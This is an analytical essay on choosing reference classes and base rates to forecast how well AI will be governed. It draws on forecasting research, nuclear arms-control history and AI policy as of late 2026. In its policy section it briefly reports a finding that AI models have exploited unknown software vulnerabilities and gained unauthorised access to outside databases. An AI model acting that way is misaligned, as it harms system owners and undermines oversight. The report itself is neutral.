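# Choosing reference classes when forecasting how well AI will be governed

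## Reference classes, base rates and what it means to govern AI well

People who forecast how well governments and companies will govern artificial intelligence (AI) have no finished case to study, so most of them reason from the history of how one other technology or industry has been governed. They usually choose nuclear weapons, biotechnology, finance, the internet or social media. These histories differ so much that the choice of precedent can determine the forecast before anyone considers AI itself.

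Suppose two forecasters are asked whether governments will have the most capable AI systems under effective control by 2040. One thinks of nuclear weapons and answers "probably". The United States put the bomb and its materials under a civilian government agency by a statute of 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Most states later joined a treaty against the spread of the weapons, nine states have them today, and none has used one in war since 1945. The other forecaster thinks of social media and answers "probably not". Facebook opened in 2004, but the European Union's main law on illegal content and other risks on large platforms, the Digital Services Act, dates from 2022, by which time billions of people used such services every day. Neither forecaster has mentioned how companies train AI systems, who owns the chips or what the systems can do. Both could defend their choice of comparison, because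 AI worries defence ministries, as the bomb did, and private companies are bringing it to the public quickly, as they did with social media.

### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to help predict its outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred. A forecaster takes the outside view by starting from the outcomes of the past cases, and the inside view by starting from the details and causes of the new case.

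An entry on the outside view at LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, illustrates the difference with an experiment by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross. Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also gave an average answer of one day before. Their past experience would have given them an accurate forecast, but they did not use it. Picturing the task in more detail seems to make forecasts worse. In another experiment, students who visualised when and where they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

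Suppose one student has written twenty essays and finished two of them at least ten days early, a base rate of 10%. Her next essay is on a subject she knows well. She has written four essays on such subjects, including both of the early ones, which gives a base rate of 50%. But the next essay also falls in an exam term, and she finished none of her six exam-term essays early, which gives 0%. All three figures are correct. The reference class problem is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event determines which class to use. Philosophers of probability disagree about whether the problem has a general solution. Narrowing the class may not help the student either, because if she has never written on a familiar subject in an exam term, the class that fits her essay best has no cases in it.

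People disagree about how far the lesson of the essays applies to new technology. According to LessWrong, the economist Robin Hanson argues that technology forecasters should also look for a class of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answers that this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's far more closely than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. If one side compares the internet with agriculture and the other compares it with television, they are playing what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", and neither can show that its comparison is the right one. The objection is strong for AI governance, where forecasters have no equivalent of a student's twenty earlier essays. But it gives no reason to trust the inside view more, since a forecaster with an unfamiliar task can be as over-optimistic as a student with a familiar one.

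### One analogy, or a class with a count

Most talk of precedents in AI policy concerns single analogies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer suggested that a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, while the internet's model may suit low-risk AI. For AI that is easy to obtain and still very dangerous, Vermeer pointed to genetic engineering as a precedent and advised caution about copying the way governments handled encryption.

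That is useful advice for somebody designing an institution. It contains no frequency, however, and a forecaster who wants a probability has to get one from somewhere. With a single precedent the base rate can only be 0% or 100%, which nobody should believe. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a more sober reading. It assumes that, before any case is in, every underlying rate of success is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance of success in the next case is then

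(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

One success in one case gives a probability of 2/3, and one failure in one case gives 1/3. The two forecasters of 2040 can therefore justify about 67% and 33%, and only if each treats the chosen precedent as fully comparable to AI. Nine successes in ten cases would justify 10/12, or 83%. A forecaster who wants to go above 67% with the bomb as the only precedent needs a causal argument, such as that inspectors could count chips as they count uranium, and is then using the inside view.

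Counts also have a weakness, because putting a treaty on whaling and a treaty on warheads in one class requires someone to decide what success means for both and judge them by the same standard.

### Four tests in place of "governed well"

In the question about 2040, this difficulty lies in the words "effective control". Both forecasters could watch the same events for fourteen years and both claim to have been right, one because governments had signed a treaty and the other because fraudsters were still using AI to rob pensioners. Organisers of forecasting surveys on AI governance have the same problem, because somebody must later be able to mark each answer right or wrong. "Governed well" therefore has to be defined as a set of outcomes that a stranger could check against the record, and four outcomes are enough for every precedent.

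Adoption means whether governments adopted binding rules, and how many years after the first public alarm they did so. Laws and treaties count as binding, but pledges that a company can drop without penalty do not. Dating the first alarm takes some judgement. For AI, it might be the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, or the open letter of March 2023, in which thousands of people called for a pause in training the largest models. If it was the letter, the European Commission proposed its AI law two years before the alarm.

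Compliance covers whether those bound by the rules obeyed them and whether the rules lasted. If legislators repeal a strict law before its first enforcement case, the law counts as a success on adoption but a failure on compliance.

Rules pass the harm test if the damage lawmakers meant them to prevent stayed low. Passing does not show that the rules were the cause, because the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or everyone may have been lucky.

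Cost covers the benefits people lost because the rules were too strict or badly aimed. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because nobody can count the medicines that companies never developed. Without it, though, a total ban on a useful technology would look like a perfect success.

A policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. American temperance societies began campaigning nationally against alcohol in the 1820s and won a constitutional amendment in 1919, so prohibition passed on adoption, though very slowly. It failed on compliance, because bootleggers supplied drinkers in every large city. The states repealed the amendment in 1933. Its record on harm is mixed. Americans drank less, especially in the early years, but the country lost a legal brewing industry and the taxes it had paid.

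Leaded petrol has almost the reverse record. Workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in 1924 and newspapers reported it, but the federal government didn't begin to phase out the lead until the 1970s. Refiners then complied, and the lead in Americans' blood fell steeply. If the test is harm, whether governance succeeded depends on whether we start counting in 1924 or in the 1970s. People who cite either case as a plain success or failure of governance have chosen a test, usually without saying so.

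### AI governance in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding law, the AI Act of 2024. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most other rules, and enforcement, began on 2 August 2026. A May 2026 amendment moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

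The United States has no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board-level review by then.

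Several states have gone further. California's SB 53, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports, took effect in January 2026, and an Illinois law takes effect in 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

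International bodies mostly talk. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, which meets next in May 2027. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military AI decisions, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government explained how.

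### Why the outcome is still open

AI governance already partly meets the test of adoption. Binding rules exist in Europe and in some American states, but Congress has not yet written a national standard. Governments also still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a phrase from the chairs of the first UN dialogue that the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes.

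Compliance has hardly begun. The White House pledges remain voluntary and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. In Europe, companies that follow certain standards would be presumed to comply, but the bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

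Some early evidence suggests that strict AI rules may not last. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one built around notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Lawmakers in both Colorado and Brussels changed their laws before the central duties on high-risk systems took effect. Whether that counts against them depends on the cost test. In contrast to the Colorado critics, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the European amendment provided more time but left the overregulation in place.

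The evidence on harm is limited and changing. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The UN panel similarly warned in July that clear evidence may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). California responded by requiring companies to disclose what they know, which may improve the evidence but does not by itself make any model safer.

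American politics could still change the rules. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but states kept passing such laws (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith and colleagues think a federal standard is possible but expect the patchwork of state laws to continue (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast). A second RAISE Act proposed in New York would require developers to have independent audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York’s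 RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). New York could probably make those audits compulsory under Trahan's version of the federal bill, but under the original wording they would probably remain a promise, as they are in the White House accord.

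## What research on forecasting says about choosing a reference class

A forecaster estimating the probability that American AI companies will face compulsory outside audits by 2030 can choose from several reference classes. She could count voluntary industry pledges that later became law, federal safety laws for new technologies, or bills in Congress that would have overridden state rules. Each count would probably give a different base rate. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about which one she ought to use. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether looking at past cases improves forecasts at all, with more encouraging results.

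### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The usual starting point is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule to use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) includes his example of a man of forty with tuberculosis, whose doctor could estimate his chance of dying from the death rate of men of forty or from that of tuberculosis patients. Reichenbach thought it obvious that the doctor should follow the rule. If a hospital has good records on men of forty with tuberculosis, the doctor should use the death rate from those records and ignore both broader classes.

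The word "reliable" is important because the class that fits an event perfectly contains only that event, and nobody knows the frequency there until the event is over. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, gives the example of a New York Mets home game in which Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. A fan who has the team's record in all home games and in those Gooden pitched, but no figures for Hernandez, should use the record in the home games Gooden pitched.

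The philosopher Henry Kyburg, whose system Loui programmed, made the rule more exact by stating each frequency as a range. A forecaster should use the narrower class unless its range contains the range of the broader one. If the fan knows only that the Mets win between 0% and 100% of games in the narrower class, but that they win between 30% and 50% of home games, she should use the range for home games.

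Reichenbach's rule fails when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, because neither is narrower. The doctor may have death rates for men of forty and for tuberculosis patients, but none for men of forty with tuberculosis. The doctor can infer almost nothing about that group's death rate from the other two, since men of forty might survive the disease more often than other patients, or less often. In Kyburg's system, if two such classes have conflicting ranges, neither can be used, and the doctor has to look for another class. Reichenbach recommended collecting data on the overlap.

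Somebody forecasting AI governance can't enlarge a small reference class by finding more cases, as a hospital can. Very few technologies besides AI belong in a class with both nuclear weapons and social media. Strong encryption may be one, but more research won't find another twenty.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a forecaster in this position can still draw a conclusion. In the paper's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor of a block where 60% of south-side residents and 40% of third-floor residents own cars. Thorn takes every pair of one south-side resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does, because Robert cannot both own a car and not own one. Both people own cars in half of the remaining pairs, so Thorn puts Robert's chance of owning a car at 50%.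 The same calculation would also bring the two forecasters of 2040, one with 67% from the bomb and the other with 33% from social media, to 50%.

But if only 10% of the residents in each class own cars, the method lowers Robert's chance to about 1%. That makes sense if half of all residents on the block own cars, because each fact about Robert is then strong evidence that he doesn't. If 10% of the whole block own cars, though, neither fact is evidence either way, and his chance should still be 10%. So a forecaster who combines two precedents this way also needs to know how often technologies in general are governed well, and estimating that requires another reference class.

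### Why other accounts of probability have the same problem

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects versions of all the main accounts of probability, not just the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. The classical account gives each possible outcome an equal share of the probability, so the result depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the list is "governments control AI" and "they don't", the chance of control is 1/2. If it is "one government controls AI", "a treaty does" and "nobody does", the chance is 2/3. The propensity account treats a probability as the tendency of a certain kind of situation to produce a certain outcome, so the forecaster has to decide which kind of situation this is.

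Treating a probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid the reference class problem if beliefs should also follow known frequencies, because someone still has to say which frequencies. Dropping that requirement avoids the problem, but Hájek objects that it leaves unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide action. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes the related argument that, in medicine, calling a patient's risk a degree of belief doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know which facts should shape the belief.

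Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The man with tuberculosis has one chance of dying given that he is forty and another given that he is ill, and there is no further question about which is his real chance. Hájek concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which conditional probability to act on, which is the question a forecaster cares about.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that even the odds in a casino depend on what the forecaster leaves out. In the 1960s, for example, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds did. According to Höltgen, a set of probabilities is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that over some set of events, the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of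 a hundred events, about sixty should occur. Someone with hundreds of predictions can therefore try several ways of choosing reference classes and keep the one with the best calibration. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly concludes that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. The question about 2040 will have only one answer, so any evidence for a way of choosing classes has to come from other questions.

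### How a reference class forecast works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a procedure for such forecasts in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a routine for planners. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps. The planner first picks a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with her own. She then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally places her project within it.

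Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than their planners had forecast. A planner using reference class forecasting who estimated $1 billion for a new line would start from about $1.45 billion, before considering the soil or the contractor. The average overrun was 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, so someone planning a railway tunnel could use either the rail class or the bridge and tunnel class. In 2004 the British transport department and the Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had reviewed several hundred earlier forecasts and found that none had used it.

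Kahneman liked to illustrate the method with a failure of his own. His team was writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought that their own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known the relevant history but had not thought of it when he made his first estimate.

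Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure had two further refinements, which Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, describe. The expert also makes a forecast from the details of the case and estimates how well such forecasts have predicted outcomes before. She then moves her forecast towards the class average, and moves it further the worse the record is. In the simplest version,

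adjusted forecast = class average + *r* × (own forecast − class average),

where *r* is the correlation between past forecasts of this kind and the outcomes. If the teams that finished took 8.5 years on average, the expert's own guess is 2 years and *r* is 0.2, the adjusted forecast is 8.5 − 0.2 × 6.5, or 7.2 years. With an *r* of 1 the class makes no difference, and with an *r* of 0 nothing else does.

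Nobody can estimate *r* for AI governance, because hardly anyone has scored long-range forecasts of regulation. A cautious forecaster would set it low. The forecast would then be close to the class average, so any error from choosing the wrong class would carry over almost in full.

Flyvbjerg blames bad forecasts partly on optimism and partly on planners who deliberately understate costs to win funding, and argues that reference class forecasting bypasses both. That seems too hopeful about the second group, who could also pick a flattering class. The British government appointed Flyvbjerg and a consultancy to work out standard adjustments for selected classes of project, which left individual planners less room to choose, whereas companies and campaigners in AI policy choose their own precedents.

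### Few close cases or many distant ones

The two demands in Flyvbjerg's first step pull against each other, and a little arithmetic shows how strongly. If the true rate of success in a class is *p*, an estimate from *n* independent cases has a typical error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from five cases is typically off by about 18 percentage points, and an estimate from a hundred cases by about 4. The hundred cases also match the new case less well, so their true rate may differ from the rate for cases like the new one. On average, the squares of these two errors add up. A hundred loosely matched cases therefore give a better estimate than five perfectly matched ones unless the true rate in the broad class is off by more than about 17 points. A forecaster who sets aside a hundred treaties because AI is different, and relies on five close precedents instead,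 should believe that the difference changes the rate by at least that much.

The choice of reference class would hardly have mattered in assessing the American case for invading Iraq. In 2002 the intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) calculate the estimates that somebody who knew nothing about Iraq might have given. Eight of the world's 194 countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them, a base rate of 4%. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together the rate was 13%, and among the 18 countries of the Middle East it was 17%. The highest of these rates is about four times the lowest, but all three are far below the official estimate. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered any such figure.

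The analysts could easily have constructed a reference class that reassured them. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. For the very few countries with a similar history, an official estimate of "highly probable" would have looked reasonable. This class fits Iraq far better than "countries of the Middle East" does, but it would have led to the wrong answer.

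People's sense of which cases are similar can also mislead them when they have plenty of data. Theising and colleagues tested this on the sales of 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019. For each firm in each year, they grouped earlier cases that resembled it in one respect and checked how well those firms' later growth predicted its own. Grouping firms by industry, as analysts typically do, gave the worst forecasts one, three and five years ahead. The best classes grouped firms by how much their operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs, had changed over several years. One year ahead, the distribution of growth predicted from these classes was off by an average of only 0.17 percentage points at the nine points the researchers checked.

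Comparing AI with the internet because both run on computers is rather like comparing firms because they are in the same industry. A less obvious feature, such as how many companies a regulator has to watch, may better predict whether rules succeed. But Theising and colleagues could find the useful feature only because they had more than 300,000 yearly observations to test it on.

Theising and colleagues also compared their classes with the forecasts of professional analysts. For Amazon, 43 analysts predicted sales growth of between 14% and 23% in the year after 2018. Only about one in four to one in eight of the comparable cases had grown that fast, so Theising and colleagues advised the analysts to question their reasons. Amazon's sales then grew by about 20%. A forecaster may depart from a base rate if she has good reasons, and the analysts apparently had them.

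### Experiments with analogies

People who forecast by analogy usually think of one analogy and argue from it. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a stricter procedure on decisions in eight conflicts. Experts listed the analogies they could think of, rated how similar each was to the new conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of that conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not adjust it to suit their intuitions.

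Experts who did not use the procedure were right in 32% of their forecasts, little better than chance, while experts who used it were right in 46%. Accuracy rose to 60% among those who used it, could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration did not improve accuracy.

The 60% figure probably partly reflects the experts themselves, not just the procedure, because someone who has lived through a similar dispute may judge a new one better by any method. Eight conflicts are also a small sample. Still, the result suggests a simple way to improve forecasts about AI governance. Organisers could ask former weapons inspectors and bank supervisors, who have direct experience of precedents that others only read about, to list and rate several analogies each.

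In 2012, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer applied the idea of weighting past cases by their similarity in studies of private-equity investments and film revenues. Theising and colleagues criticize both this work and Green and Armstrong's for letting forecasters choose the comparisons themselves, since they may have listed whatever came to mind most easily. This is a serious worry for AI, because far more people know about the atomic bomb than about how governments made steam boilers safe.

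### What the forecasting tournaments found

The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began in 2011. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers either to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training covered reference classes, base rates, averaging, updating and common biases. Each year the organisers offered 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

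Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0, for perfect forecasts, to 2. For a yes-or-no question, the score is twice the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always says 50% therefore scores 0.5.

| Tournament | Control group | Trained group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
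| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The improvement appeared in all four years, and random assignment makes it likely that the training caused it. It was small in absolute terms. In the last year, it was about what a forecaster would gain by giving the actual outcome a probability of 58% instead of 56%. That is a good result for an hour's work, but it is too small to settle a disagreement between a forecaster who says 33% and one who says 67%.

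It is less clear that comparison classes caused the improvement. In the first year, another group was trained in scenarios, which covered assumptions, causes, and the best and worst cases. This training is closer to the inside view, yet the group improved by 11%, as much as the group trained in base rates. From the second year on, the organisers combined the two kinds of training.

Chang and colleagues have one piece of evidence specifically about comparison classes. In the last year, they asked trained forecasters to tick boxes showing which principles they had used. The 580 explanations with the comparison-class box ticked had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for trained forecasters' explanations with no box ticked and 0.49 for the control group. The gap is large, but forecasters chose when to tick the box, and those who ticked it may simply have been better forecasters.

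People are also bad at reporting how they reasoned. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues therefore looked at what forecasters had written. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes from words such as "year", "last" and "average". One question was whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's desire for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The past record was the better guide, since no such launch happened in that period, but North Korea tested a medium-range missile two days later, on 2 October.

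In the 2019 tournament, the use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy among 485 people whom IARPA recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. In the data from the earlier tournaments, the correlation was 0.32. Squaring these correlations shows that the use of comparison classes is associated with about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. For the last of the earlier tournaments, Karvetski and colleagues could also compare the program's scores with the ticked boxes. The scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, against 0.15 for the boxes, and the two measures agreed only weakly. These results support the link with accuracy but cast some doubt on the boxes as evidence for it.

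The link between mentioning comparison classes and forecasting accurately is a correlation. Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes also wrote more, and careful people may do both. Length predicted accuracy less well than comparison classes did, so length cannot fully explain the link. Karvetski and colleagues describe training as having a strong effect on the use of comparison classes, but after they controlled for length the effect was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An effect that small can hardly explain most of the improvement from training.

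Setting competing views against each other predicted accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 in the two sets of data. Nobody has shown that this habit causes better forecasts, but the finding fits the advice to work through several reference classes and ask why they lead to different forecasts. It also counts against picking one class and defending it.

### From three months to fourteen years

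The questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average. Only 15 of the 399 concerned technology, and the examples that Karvetski and colleagues give are a nuclear accident and a deal between two Italian telecoms companies. Most things don't change in three months, so a forecaster who checks the record does well by predicting that they won't. The question about the control of AI runs until 2040. American voters will have elected a president three more times by then, so the record of the past few years may be a poor guide.

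Theising and colleagues' forecasts of corporate sales generally became less accurate at longer horizons. The ranking of the reference classes also changed, as industry classes were the worst choice up to five years ahead but not at ten. A method of choosing classes that works best on short questions may therefore do worse than others on long ones, and no tournament has yet run long enough to test this.

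Some questions about AI governance resemble those in the tournaments, such as whether a bill will pass by a certain date or whether six companies will hire auditors by the end of the month. Both concern events that happen often and leave a clear record. The evidence for using base rates on such questions is fairly good, but it is much weaker for the harm test, where the forecaster may have to judge a kind of damage that has never occurred.

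Flyvbjerg admits that forecasts from past cases may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. He also argues that the outside view helps most with projects that are new to their planners, because planners deceive themselves most about those. In later work he calls the habit of seeing one's own project as one of a kind "uniqueness bias". Much of the work of governing AI is familiar, even if AI is as unusual as its developers believe. Legislators bargain over bills, companies lobby against them and agencies struggle to hire inspectors. Airlines and hospitals were reporting safety incidents long before California asked AI companies to do so, and a forecast of whether AI companies will comply can start with how many airlines and hospitals did.

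## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

People who cite nuclear technology as a precedent for AI may mean any of three histories, each of which is a different reference class. In 1946 governments tried to put all dangerous atomic work under one international authority, and failed. Since the 1960s they have tried to limit how many countries have the bomb and how many bombs there are, with much more success. They have also licensed civil reactors since the 1950s. Those reactors have killed few people, but critics say the rules kept companies from building many more.

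### The plan for an international monopoly

In 1944, a year before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start negotiating over its control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals that followed. The most detailed was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written by a group of consultants under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

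The consultants thought inspections alone would fail, because a country with its own uranium plants could divert some of the material and hide the loss. They therefore wanted a United Nations authority to own every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would keep only safe activities, such as running power stations. An inspector who found a national uranium enrichment plant would not have to work out what it was for, because its existence would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no single country could seize most of them if the system collapsed.

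Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, revised it to remove the Security Council's veto over punishments and return mining to private companies. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining assets, its uranium and the state of its research, before the Americans decided whether to go ahead. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the Americans destroying their bombs within three months, and wanted to keep the veto.

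On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The *New York Herald Tribune* called the result "a historic agreement on major principles", in a report that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further, though someone applying the adoption test on the evening of the vote might have recorded a pass.

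Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. According to archive documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but he may only have wanted a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

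The plan for international control was never adopted, so nobody tested whether states would comply. It also failed to prevent harm, if the harm was an arms race. The superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The plan's drawbacks are unknowable, though a single world authority might well have built reactors slowly. Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 probability of success after one failure in one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on the outcome of one episode. They add that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. This is consistent with calling the failure "overdetermined" only if the shock was very large. For example, one historian thinks that if Stalin had died in 1945, more accommodating leaders might have taken over.

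### How the treaty and its inspectors work

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and governments founded it in 1957. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved believed they couldn't stop it, and governments chose the controls they could agree on over those that would have been hardest to evade.

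The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, and in return they promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, but keep the right to civil nuclear technology.

An inspection works like a financial audit. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras, and return later to check whether the figures still match. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors look for losses of about that size.

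An audit of declared material won't reveal a secret plant. Iraq was a member of the treaty, but inspectors missed most of its weapons programme until Iraq was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. Scheinman (2021) lists the protocol among the "major nonproliferation wins" of the 1990s, along with the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. In the same decade, A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology on the black market, and India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

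Inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's board of 35 countries, which can refer it to the Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency itself cannot punish anyone. Only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and its permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took 25 years to adopt, if Hiroshima counts as the alarm. Its record on compliance looks excellent. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built the bomb while under the treaty and its inspections. However, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they didn't violate the treaty by building weapons. Most members gave up little by joining, since they could still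 build nuclear power stations. Ukraine may be an exception. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the treaty in 1994, and Russia has invaded it twice since. But Ukraine probably couldn't have used the weapons, because Moscow controlled the launch codes.

### Ten countries out of how many?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) notes that he also mentioned 25 as a possibility for the 1970s at the same news conference. By the end of 1975 there were six counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, or seven counting India too, which had tested a device in 1974.

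Extrapolating from the past rate would have given a much better forecast. Four countries had built the bomb in eighteen years, or one every four and a half years, which implies two or three more by 1975. Kennedy had a causal reason to expect something worse, because reactors were spreading and a country that runs reactors learns skills it needs for a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that this did not happen because a civil programme also makes a secret weapons project easier for outsiders to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Governments created much of this pressure because they feared the spread of the bomb, so the fear may have been partly a "self-defeating prophecy". Kennedy's forecast was inaccurate, but it may have been useful because it helped prevent what it predicted. Forecasts of AI disasters could also prove wrong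 but useful if people act on them.

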